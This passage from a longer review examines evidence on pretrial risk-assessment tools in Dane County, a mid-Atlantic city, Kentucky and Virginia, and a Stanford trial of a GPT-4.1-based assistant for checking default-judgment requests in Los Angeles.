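The 5.6 points are a net figure, so the printout may have changed decisions in many more than 5.6% of cases. The effect would be 5.6 points if the printout moved commissioners towards the recommendation in 5.6% of cases and never away from it, but also if it moved them towards it in 15.6% of cases and away from it in 10%. A commissioner might move away if, for example, the printout showed that a recommendation for cash bail rested on missed hearings from long ago. Based on the table, the share of cases in which the printout moved commissioners towards the recommendation could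 be anything from 5.6% to 30.1%, because commissioners without the printout disagreed with the recommendation in 30.1% of cases. The trial alone cannot narrow this range, since each case was decided only once.

Some of these changes may not have been deference to the recommendation. The printout also listed an arrestee's earlier offences and missed court dates, and prosecutors told Greiner and colleagues that their own searches of criminal records were sometimes less thorough than the PSA search. A commissioner may therefore have changed her mind because of a fact she learned from the printout. One judge who used the printouts at later bail reviews said that he looked at the scores and the underlying records but paid little attention to the recommendation. A third group of cases, in which commissioners saw the records without the scores or recommendation, would have separated the effect of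 the records from the effect of the scores and recommendation.

The lawyers may also have deferred to the recommendations. Both sides received the printout, and commissioners ordinarily gave a signature bond when the prosecutor agreed to one. If a prosecutor stopped asking for cash after reading a favourable recommendation, the result would appear in the trial as an effect on the commissioner's decision.

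Still, the recommendation sometimes determined the decision. In one hearing described by PBS Wisconsin, the prosecution wanted $300 in cash and the defence wanted a signature bond. The commissioner called it "a close call" and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment".

### The mistakes that nobody can see

To find out whether these changes improved decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues use the arrestee's later conduct as the reference standard. A decision is correct if the commissioner gives a signature bond to someone who then behaves, or sets cash bail for someone who would have misbehaved on a signature bond. That leaves two kinds of error:

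- A *miss* (false negative) is a signature bond for someone who goes on to misbehave.
- A *false alarm* (false positive) is cash bail for someone who would have behaved on a signature bond.

Misses are easy to count because the court knows who received a signature bond and what they did next. But when a commissioner sets cash bail, nobody can observe what the arrestee would have done on a signature bond. This problem, called selective labels, makes it impossible to count false alarms directly.

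Calculating accuracy only for people who received signature bonds can give a high score to a commissioner who sets cash bail too often. A commissioner who gave signature bonds only to the ten safest of a hundred arrestees might have a perfect record on those ten, while setting cash bail for dozens of people who did not need it.

Statistical adjustment does not reliably solve the problem either. Researchers could use the behavior of people who received signature bonds to estimate how people with similar records who received cash bail would have behaved. But a commissioner hears things at the hearing that are not in the data, and may have set cash bail because of them.

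### Why random assignment solves the problem

Ben-Michael and colleagues show that the *change* in the error rate can be calculated even though neither group's error rate is known. Take the arrestees in one group and define four shares:

- *M*: received a signature bond and misbehaved
- *B*: received a signature bond and behaved
- *F*: received cash bail but would have behaved on a signature bond
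- *G*: would have behaved on a signature bond, whatever they received

The error rate is *M* + *F*, and *F* is unobservable. But everyone who would have behaved received either a signature bond or cash bail, so *G* = *B* + *F*, which means *F* = *G* − *B*. Substituting this gives

error rate = *M* + *G* − *B*

*G* is still unknown. However, it describes the arrestees themselves, not what the commissioner decided, and a coin flip put them in their groups. Apart from chance differences, *G* is therefore the same whether or not the commissioner saw the printout. When one error rate is subtracted from the other, *G* cancels:

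change in error rate = (*M* with printout − *M* without) − (*B* with printout − *B* without)

Everything on the right-hand side is observable. The invented figures below show how this works for two groups of 1,000 arrestees.

| | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, misbehaved | 180 | 165 |
| Signature bond, behaved | 570 | 585 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 250 |
| Errors if 700 would have behaved | 310 | 280 |
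| Errors if 760 would have behaved | 370 | 340 |

The number of errors depends on how many people would have behaved, which nobody knows. The improvement is 30 errors either way.

In this example the printout prevents 15 misses and 15 false alarms. The two reductions are equal whenever the number of signature bonds stays the same, because giving a bond to someone who would behave instead of someone who would misbehave corrects two decisions. Dane County was close to this situation, with 705 signature bonds in each group, so the printout could improve accuracy there almost only by helping commissioners better choose who received them.

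The argument also assumes that the printout affects arrestees' conduct only through the choice of bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that this assumption would fail if hearing about the recommendation from a judge changed how an arrestee behaved. The commissioner in the PBS Wisconsin story announced the recommendation in open court, although this seems unlikely to have had much effect on the defendant.

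Supervision is a more serious concern. According to Greiner and colleagues, the county's pretrial office generally used the level of supervision recommended on the printout when a case had one. When a case had no printout, the office used its own judgment. Two arrestees with identical signature bonds could thus have received different supervision depending on the coin flip. If closer supervision changes behaviour, the calculation would partly measure the effect of supervision rather than the commissioner's accuracy.

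Commissioners also decided cases in both groups, so what they learned from the printouts could have influenced their decisions in cases without one. This would make the groups more alike and hide some of the printouts' effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues reduce this risk by using only first arrests, and they cite earlier evidence that a printout in one case did not affect the decision in the next.

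### No detectable gain in accuracy

Showing commissioners the recommendation did not significantly change their overall error rate, their misses or their false alarms. The published article reports this for new arrests, and the preprint also reports it for missed court dates and violent arrests. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant evidence that commissioners overrode the recommendation correctly more often when they could see it.

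The result is weaker evidence of no effect than it may seem. If the printout only ever moved commissioners towards the recommendation, it changed 5.6% of decisions, so the error rate could have fallen by at most 5.6 percentage points, even if every change corrected an error. The margin of error is about seven points either way, according to a rough calculation that assumes a quarter of people with signature bonds had a new arrest, although Ben-Michael and colleagues call their estimates relatively precise. Their adjustments for arrestees' characteristics should narrow the margin somewhat, but the interim data could still easily have missed a real improvement or decline. With all of the trial's cases, the margin would be closer to four and a half points.

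They also searched for the kinds of case in which commissioners should see the PSA. When the outcome was a new arrest, the best rule they found was to show the recommendation only when both scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on. It lowered the estimated error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing it. Since they chose the rule because it did well on these data, it would probably do less well on new cases.

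### Following the recommendation every time

Ben-Michael and colleagues could estimate how a system that automatically followed the recommendation would perform, even though the trial had no such group, because they knew the recommendation in every case. When the commissioner and the recommendation agree, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree.

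In 284 of the 943 cases without a printout, the commissioner's decision differed from the recommendation. In 195 of these, the commissioner gave a signature bond when the recommendation was cash bail, so the arrestee's conduct after release shows which was right. In the other 89, the commissioner set cash bail when the recommendation was a signature bond. The right answer in those cases is unknown, but it is possible to calculate the best and worst cases.

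Suppose 49 of the 195 had a new arrest, which matches the 25% rate in the whole sample. The recommendation was then right about 49 people and wrong about 146. Among the other 89, it was right about however many would have avoided a new arrest, which could be anywhere from none to all of them.

| Errors from always following the recommendation, compared with the commissioners | Best case | Worst case |
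|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 57 more | 146 more |
| Misses | 49 fewer | 40 more |
| All errors | 8 more | 186 more |

In this illustration, the recommendation produces many more false alarms whatever the truth about the 89, but it could produce more or fewer misses. The actual findings were similar, in that always following the recommendation would have produced substantially more false alarms than the commissioners' decisions did, with no significant difference in misses.

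Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the PSA alone is less accurate than the commissioners. The evidence is clear for violent arrests, and for new arrests among non-white arrestees. For new arrests in the whole sample, the evidence is unclear when misses and false alarms are weighted equally.

Some of the excess false alarms also come from the county's threshold for recommending cash bail. The framework recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while commissioners working without it set cash bail in 25%. A formula that reserved cash bail for higher scores would produce fewer false alarms but more misses, without any change to the PSA. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the choice of threshold as a value judgment, which data cannot settle.

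Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave Llama 3, an open language model, the same information about each arrestee that the PSA uses and asked it to decide as a Dane County judge. It too produced far more false alarms than the commissioners in every group of arrestees the researchers examined. Llama 3 is now an old model, and it had neither the police affidavit nor the lawyers' arguments, so this result is weak evidence of how a current model with the full file would do. The same method could test a current model without a new trial, because the only new data it needs are the model's decisions in the old cases.

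### How many misses a false alarm is worth

Most people would not treat the two errors as equally bad. A false alarm may keep someone in jail for weeks who would have come to court anyway. A miss may mean a skipped hearing, or it may mean that someone gets hurt. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore give a miss a cost of 1 and a false alarm a cost of *w*, and compare

total cost = misses + *w* × false alarms

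With *w* = 1, this is the ordinary error count. With *w* = 2, one unnecessary cash bail is as bad as two misses.

In the illustration above, the recommendation at best produces 57 more false alarms and 49 fewer misses. Even then, the commissioners do better if 57*w* is greater than 49, or *w* is above about 0.86. In the real data, which also have sampling error, the commissioners were clearly better once *w* reached 1.78 for new arrests, 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent arrests. Below these values neither was clearly better, so the recommendation was not clearly better at any weight tested, from 0.01 to 100.

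The threshold for violent arrests is low because such arrests are rare. If only about one arrestee in twenty has a new violent arrest, nearly all cash bail counts as a false alarm, and a system that recommends more of it looks worse. Yet people are likely to care most about misses that involve violence. At *w* = 0.35, one miss is as bad as nearly three false alarms. The trial gives no clear answer for someone who thinks that failing to prevent a violent crime is ten times as bad as imposing cash bail unnecessarily.

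### The final data

The published article, from September 2025, still used the interim data, which followed arrestees for only one of the planned two years. It describes its results as an illustration of the method. The manual for the researchers' software, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2025), states more directly that they use the data "only to illustrate methods, not to draw substantive conclusions". The article's abstract gives the findings without this warning.

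Danser, Greiner and colleagues had published a summary of the full trial's results in January 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The results confirm that the printout moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. For example, among arrestees with a score of 5 out of 6 for new arrests, the share with a signature bond fell from 58% to 45%. Most of that fall was matched by a rise in cash bail of $500 or less, from 19% to 30%. In the interim analysis, all cash bail counts as the same decision, so a change from $500 to $5,000 would not have shown up.

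The changed decisions had no detectable effect on arrestees' later outcomes. In the full trial, 28% of arrestees with a printout were arrested again, compared with 27% of those without one. The two groups also did not differ significantly in arrests for violent crimes, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended, or measures of racial fairness.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The first is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk arrestees well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA, which found that they give a randomly chosen person who misbehaved a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

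The second explanation is that cash bail hardly changes behaviour. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave on a signature bond but not with cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same either way.

If cash bail prevents little misconduct, equal arrest rates are weak evidence about accuracy. Commissioners could have become much better at predicting who would misbehave, and the arrest rate would barely have changed. The error-rate calculation does not have this weakness, but Ben-Michael and colleagues appear not to have published it for the full data.

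The county ended the randomization, and with it the comparison group, before either result was available. A December 2019 memo by a county policy manager, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), announced that from 3 January 2020 staff would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody.

### Whether a correct prediction is a correct decision

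The 5% estimate also raises doubts about the reference standard. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 arrestees would be arrested again if released on a signature bond, and that cash bail would prevent this for 50 of them. A commissioner who set cash bail for only those 250 would score perfectly against that standard. But for 200 of them, cash bail would not prevent a new arrest and might keep them in jail.

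Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A better standard would be to compare what each arrestee would do under both kinds of bond, and count cash bail as right only if it prevented misconduct. But nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so this would require stronger assumptions than the coin flip justifies.

Under Wisconsin law, a commissioner may set the amount of bail only as high as necessary to ensure that the defendant comes to court. Other conditions, such as an order to stay away from a victim, are supposed to protect the public. Greiner and colleagues report that in practice the choice between cash and signature bonds also focused mainly on whether the defendant would come to the next hearing. Missed court dates are therefore a fairer test of these decisions than new arrests. If decisions are judged by new arrests, a commissioner who gives a signature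 bond to someone certain to attend every hearing but likely to shoplift may have applied the law correctly and still be counted as making a mistake.

The results also may not apply elsewhere. A defence lawyer took part in every hearing in Dane County, and commissioners there were already lenient, giving 72% of arrestees only a signature bond between 2012 and 2016. In a county that sets cash bail for most people, the same printout could lead to many more releases. The lab is running similar trials in other places.

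The printout may have had one benefit that arrestees' later conduct would not show. In the interim data, the type and amount of bail varied considerably less among arrestees with a printout than among those without. If some of the variation without a printout came from which commissioner was on duty, the printout may have made bail fairer without improving predictions of who would return to court.

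## Bail algorithms elsewhere, whether overrides are right and why judges comply

Dane County's commissioners went against the recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where they saw it. Court records rarely show whether such overrides are right. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates this for bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Research in Kentucky and Virginia helps explain why judges follow some recommendations and ignore others.

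### Comparing judges with the tool at the same release rate

The city built its own risk assessment tool from local data. The tool scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 on the risk of a new arrest, about 16% of defendants, and release for the rest, mostly with regular check-ins. Judges usually decide from a printed report before the hearing. The hearing takes place by video, generally lasts less than five minutes, and almost never includes the prosecutor.

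Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. These figures depend on whether defendants got out of jail before trial, not on what the judge intended. If the recommendation was to release, and the judge set bail that she expected the defendant to pay but he couldn't, the case counts as an override.

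The judges' release rates ranged from just over 70% to more than 95%. A lenient judge may see more misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) than a strict one because she releases riskier defendants. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the tool at her own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they ask how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who overrides the tool only because she is more lenient, but ranks defendants in the same order, will have the same misconduct rate as the tool. If her rate is higher, she is choosing whom to release less well than the tool would.

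Selective labels are a problem here too, because some of the 85% with the lowest scores were in jail. The court's rota offers a way around it. Which judge a defendant gets depends on who is on shift, so judges who work similar shifts see similar defendants but release different shares of them. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take all defendants at or below a certain risk score.
2. For each judge, plot the share of these defendants who were released against the share of the released who misbehaved.
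3. Draw a line through the judges' points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. Its height there estimates how many would have misbehaved if the whole group had gone free.
4. Repeat this for other risk scores to get the tool's misconduct rate at each release rate.

Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line usually does not have to extend far. Without the random element in the rota, the data would be consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the tool.

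### Nine judges in ten did worse than the tool

For an estimated 90% of judges, the defendants they released committed more misconduct than those the tool would have released at the same rate. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The 10% who did better than the tool amounted to about six judges. Angelova and colleagues report the same main findings in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* accepted.

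The estimate for random release is much less certain than the one for the tool. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of the judges. It also depends on an estimate that 14.7% of defendants would have misbehaved if the court had released everyone, compared with 15.9% of those it actually released. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have misbehaved if released. That is hard to believe, because many of them had the highest scores. The margin of error on the 9% is about 12 points either way, so the detained defendants may well have been riskier than the released ones.

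The comparison with the tool is more robust. In one check, Angelova and colleagues extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and made the assumption most favourable to the judges about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool. The result was similar when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, so it is unlikely that the judges were simply focusing on the most serious crimes.

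Luck does not explain all of the differences between judges. Among the 54 judges who had enough cases to split into two halves, those who did well in the first half tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise.

### What the better judges did differently

To find out what set the better judges apart, Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 judges into two groups. The "low-skill" group contains those who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the tool, and the "high-skill" group contains everyone else, so it is larger than the 10% who beat the tool. The reported averages imply that the high-skill group handled about a fifth of the cases. Its misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the tool's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above.

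The two groups of judges overrode the tool about equally often, at similar risk scores, and for defendants who looked alike on everything the tool counts. They differed in how they used information the tool ignores. Low-skill judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They were more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult, or people for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, although both did predict misconduct.

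Low-skill judges also released fewer defendants after a defendant in an unrelated case was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the high-skill judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the high-skill judges reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. Years of experience and political party did not predict which group a judge was in, but former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group.

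High-skill judges set money bail about ten percentage points less often, and more often ordered supervision, drug and alcohol conditions, or no contact with a victim. If supervision or treatment reduces misconduct, some of these judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set rather than from better predictions about whom to release.

### Kentucky adds a recommendation to a known risk level

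The judges in the mid-Atlantic city received the scores and the recommendation together, so it is hard to tell which influenced them. Kentucky introduced the scores and the recommendation separately. Its judges set bail by telephone after a pretrial officer described the case. The officer calculated a risk score from 0 to 24 but told the judge only whether the risk was low (up to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more).

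From 8 June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) covers about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, a period when the scoring method did not change. Before the law, judges set no money bail for about 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Afterwards, this share rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the share for high-risk defendants.

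The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, and this may explain some of the increase. To separate the two effects, Albright compared defendants just above and just below the boundaries between levels. The table shows how much more often judges were lenient to those just below each boundary.

| Boundary | What differs across it | Before the law | After the law |
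|---|---|---|---|
| Low and moderate (5 and 6 points) | Risk level only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Moderate and high (13 and 14 points) | Risk level and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |

At the first boundary, the gap before the law was 80% of the gap after it, so Albright infers that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. At the second boundary, the gap grew by 6.2 percentage points. After allowing for the other 20% of cases, she estimates that the recommendation itself increased leniency by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges were lenient to only 16% of defendants with a risk score of 14, so this is an increase of 30–40% in marginal cases. The estimate is close to the 5.6-percentage-point effect in Dane County.

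### Who takes the blame for a release

If judges already knew a defendant's risk level, a recommendation based on that level should not have changed their view of the risk. Albright's explanation is that it changed the consequences they would face for a mistake. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. When she sets bail that a defendant cannot pay, nobody can show that he would have stayed out of trouble if released. For example, the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*, a plain-language account of the research, describes a man who spent 83 days in jail before his trial because he could not pay $7,500.

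A judge who follows a recommendation to release takes less of the blame if the defendant misbehaves. Suppose she expects ten units of blame for releasing someone who misbehaves and two units for keeping anyone in jail. She will release a defendant only if his risk of misbehaving is below 20%, where the expected blame for releasing him is less than two units. If a recommendation to release halves the blame for a bad release to five units, she will release anyone whose risk is below 40%. The recommendation can therefore change her decision without giving her new information about the defendant or improving her prediction.

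The best evidence that judges were not just learning about risk comes from people charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk factors. Judges could already tell these people were low-risk, yet lenient decisions for this group rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 66%.

This does not prove that blame was the reason. The recommendation came from the legislature, and some judges may have followed it because they thought the law now called for more leniency. Others may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. The recommendation may also have informed judges about moderate-risk defendants, since the label "moderate" does not specify how likely misconduct is. Albright's results show that recommendations do more than pass on the risk level, but they do not distinguish between these explanations.

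Elections provide further evidence that judges comply partly to avoid blame. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual behavior shortly afterwards. The advice was presumably no more accurate in those months, but ignoring it was riskier for a judge's career.

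Misconduct changed little around the elections, but this is weak evidence about whether the extra detentions were justified. Angelova and colleagues had 38,953 cases, but the tool recommended detention in only a fifth of them, and only 17 of the 55 judges were up for re-election. If those judges detained ten percentage points more of their high-risk defendants, this would affect only 2% of their cases, so the overall misconduct rate could fall by at most two points, even if every extra detainee would have misbehaved.

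Fear of blame may also explain why sentences for sex offenders in Virginia fell overall after courts there began using a risk assessment at sentencing in the early 2000s. The fall was surprising because the state's tool for sex offenders could only raise the recommended maximum sentence. In a 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient. Many judges told them in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended.

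### Virginia's judges and young offenders

Virginia's other tool was for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, and recommended keeping those with low scores out of jail and prison. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* reports that 46% of eligible offenders scored low enough for that recommendation in 2016.

The recommendation influenced judges, but they often did not follow it. Offenders who scored just low enough to receive it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet fewer than half of all offenders recommended to avoid incarceration actually avoided it. Stevenson and Doleac found no net change in the incarceration rate and no robust evidence of less reoffending, and judges seemed to use the tool less over time.

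One reason is that judges were more lenient with young offenders than the tool recommended. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so the tool gave young offenders high scores. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. The tool raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

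Many of these overrides would count as errors if judged by reoffending, but they may have been correct given the aims of sentencing, which include punishment in proportion to blame. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for young people, and measuring accuracy cannot determine whether that tradeoff is worthwhile.

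Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges are reluctant to jail the young in bail cases too. If they are right, earlier researchers mistook some deliberate leniency for bad prediction. Angelova and colleagues partly address this concern. Judges in the city they studied may legally consider only the risk of misconduct, and most still did worse than the tool among defendants of similar age.

Reoffending is also hard to predict. Stevenson and Doleac found that even under ideal conditions, predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Virginia's tool could still sort many offenders by risk, but it is unclear how much this added to what judges already knew. Judges who gave the tool less attention over the years may have found that they learned little from it.

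### How both bail studies can be right

In Dane County, always following the recommendation would have caused many more false alarms than the commissioners' own decisions did. In the mid-Atlantic city, nine in ten judges did worse than the tool. The two studies addressed different questions, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

The Dane County analysis scored the recommendation using the county's cut-off, which called for cash bail more often than the commissioners set it on their own. Angelova and colleagues moved the cut-off to match each judge. The same tool can fail when tested with the county's cut-off and pass when the cut-off is matched to each judge. The table shows an invented example of 100 arrestees, 20 of whom would misbehave if released.

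| | Commissioner | Tool with a strict cut-off | Tool at the commissioner's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 25 | 36 | 25 |
| Of these, would have misbehaved | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| False alarms | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| Misses | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| All errors | 29 | 32 | 25 |

The tool ranks people better than the commissioner does, but the strict cut-off wastes this advantage by setting cash bail for too many of them.

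The tools and the hearings also differed. The city had developed its tool on local defendants and updated it several times, while Dane County used a national instrument that seems to have done poorly there at separating high-risk defendants from low-risk ones. Dane County's commissioners heard from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer in every case, whereas the city's judges mostly decided from a sheet of paper and so had less chance to learn anything the tool had missed.

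Finally, the city study, unlike the Dane County trial, has no comparison group of decisions made without the tool. The city's judges might have done even worse without it, so the tool might have improved their decisions even though they still did worse than the tool alone. A trial that averages over all judges, meanwhile, can find no effect if the printout helps some judges and misleads others.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider research that risk assessments have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies that found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Their review does not cite Albright. Her 30–40% effect can still be called modest, because it amounts to 5 or 6 percentage points on decisions that were rarely lenient to begin with. The 15-point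 rise across all low- and moderate-risk cases is harder to call modest.

### Frequent overrides are not a sign of care

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also find no sign that judges rely too much on these tools, citing frequent overrides and the tool's declining influence in Virginia. The decline is relevant evidence, but the frequency of overrides is weak evidence, because a judge can reject good advice and still accept bad advice.

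In the mid-Atlantic city, judges accepted 82% of recommendations. A judge who ignored the report and released 83% of defendants at random would have matched the recommendation about 72% of the time, so a lower acceptance rate does not necessarily reflect independent judgment. The acceptance rate also does not distinguish the city's better judges from its worse ones, because both groups overrode the tool about equally often.

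Judges can defer a lot to a recommendation even when their acceptance rate is low. Albright's figures imply that Kentucky's judges followed the lenient recommendation in about 46% of cases, and would have been lenient in 31% without the new law. The law was therefore responsible for up to a third of the decisions that matched the recommendation. In Dane County the acceptance rate was much higher, at 75.5%, but the printout's net effect accounted for only about 7% of the matching decisions.

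## Default judgments in Los Angeles, with reviewers checked against an audit

Debt collection cases are easier to check than bail decisions, because they depend on documents that a second person can read, while nobody can see what a detained defendant would have done if released. Researchers at Stanford University worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County to test an AI tool that helps review requests for default judgment (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*). They first audited decisions the court had already made. They then had law students review cases with or without the tool, and scored both groups against the audit.

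### Cases with only one side

In a default judgment, the plaintiff wins because the defendant never responded. This is the usual outcome when a company sues someone over a debt. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Study of Debt Collection Lawsuits in California Shows Reforms Impact* (2023) reports that only 8.8% of defendants filed an answer in California cases from 2009 to 2020. Worledge and colleagues put the response rate in Los Angeles at 6%. After winning, the plaintiff can collect from the defendant's wages or bank account. State law protects some of that income, but only 3% of defendants whose money was garnished filed the claim needed to keep the protected part.

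Many plaintiffs are debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from the original lenders. California requires them to file specific evidence before a court can enter a default judgment. No defendant is there to point out what is missing, so the court has to check for itself. In Los Angeles, staff lawyers do the checking, and Stanford's Rhode Center says this already makes the court a national leader.

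These lawyers receive up to 30,000 requests a year and have around four minutes to review each file, which averages about 55 pages. At that pace, 30,000 reviews take 2,000 hours, or roughly one full-time job.

### What the court approved

Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases from 2023 and 2024 in which the court had granted a default judgment. They found three kinds of error:

- In 4% of cases, the court should have refused judgment, for example because the claim was too old or essential evidence was missing.
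- In 10%, the plaintiff's figures were inconsistent and the court should have reduced the award.
- In 32%, the plaintiff should have corrected the complaint first.

If 4% of 30,000 requests have defects that should bar judgment, about 1,200 people a year lose cases that the court should have thrown out. Because that estimate rests on a sample of 188, the number could plausibly be from about 600 to 2,400. The 10% figure is also uncertain. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the study, found that only 4 of 100 granted cases needed a reduction.

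The researchers drew 92 of the cases from requests for judgment, without selecting for the outcome. The court refused none of them, although six had defects that should have barred judgment. A program that approved everything would match the court's decisions 100% of the time, while one that correctly refused those six would match only 93%. Training a program on these decisions has the same problem, because they include no refusals. Karin Schwartz, a California judge, warns in *Can AI reduce the work it creates?* (2026) that a court-wide tool can also repeat a mistake far more consistently than a single judge would. Appeal rates would be a poor measure of accuracy, since most defendants in these cases never take part.

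Some discrepancies may not be oversights. The audit used the requirements the court was checking as of September 2025, and staff may have read some of them less strictly when they decided the earlier cases. Accepting a claim filed after the legal deadline is a clearer mistake than accepting an address without enough evidence.

### How far to trust the audit

A practising lawyer on the research team wrote the audit guidelines with the court's judges and staff lawyers. They cover seven requirements:

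- **Consistency:** the plaintiff must not request more than the original complaint did.
- **Agreement to the debt:** the complaint must include a contract or a suitable account statement.
- **Sworn declaration:** someone with personal knowledge of the records must vouch for them under penalty of perjury.
- **Charge-off balance:** the plaintiff must state and prove what the defendant owed when the lender wrote off the debt.
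- **Last payment:** the plaintiff must state and prove its date, and must have sued within four years of it.
- **Debtor's address:** the plaintiff must state and prove the last address the lender had.
- **Chain of title:** the plaintiff must name every later buyer of the debt and prove the sales.

Three law students independently checked each file, spending about 14 minutes on it, and the majority's answer became the reference standard.

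To measure how well the annotators agreed, Worledge and colleagues used *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance. The correction matters because defects are rare. If two people each picked 9% of the files at random and called them defective, they would agree about roughly 84% of the files. The formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Annotators agreed on the charge-off balance 92% of the time, and chance alone would have produced about 84% agreement. Their agreement was therefore 8 points above chance out of a possible 16, which gives a kappa of 0.50. These figures imply that a pair of annotators both found a defect in about nine of the 188 files and disagreed on about fifteen others.

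Kappa was lowest for the charge-off balance and highest for the debtor's address, at 0.77. By convention, these values indicate "moderate" to "substantial" agreement. Kappa could not be calculated for two requirements because the annotators found no defects for either.

Kappa can be misleadingly low when almost every item has the same label. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026), three legal analysts all agreed on 80% of a small set of citations, yet kappa was −0.07. The majority vote should be more reliable than any one annotator. If annotators' mistakes about the charge-off balance were unrelated, each would be right about 96% of the time and the majority about 99.5%. But a confusing file may mislead all three in the same way. With so few defects, even one or two wrong labels could noticeably change the results.

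The audit also measures only whether someone applied the checklist correctly. The tool and the students in the trial worked from the same requirements, so if the checklist misstates the law, they could all score highly while making the same mistake.

### Recommendations with quotes attached

The tool, called the Default Assistant, uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It breaks each requirement into smaller questions and answers them in five steps:

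1. It converts the court documents into text and stores them page by page.
2. It retrieves the 4 or 10 pages that seem most relevant to the question.
3. The model picks out the quotes and tables it needs.
4. The program searches for them in the original file, copies the exact text, and discards anything it cannot find.
5. The model uses what is left to recommend "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and writes an explanation with citations.

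The reviewer can open the cited page, with the passage highlighted where possible, and then makes the decision.

The fourth step keeps invented quotes out of the explanation, but a genuine quote may still not support the conclusion. Language models often miss this problem. Verma took real legal citations and changed either the case or only the page number. GPT-4.1 detected at least 96% of the citations to an unrelated case, but only 38% of the wrong page numbers in court opinions and 52% of those in legal briefs.

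Citations also cannot show what the tool overlooked. Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, points out in *From Process to Evidence* (2026) that nothing in an AI's output reveals an omission, and that finding one means redoing the work. For example, the Default Assistant might correctly quote the complaint's date of last payment but miss an account statement that shows an earlier date. If the earlier date makes the claim too old, a reviewer who checks only the quote will miss a defect that should bar judgment.

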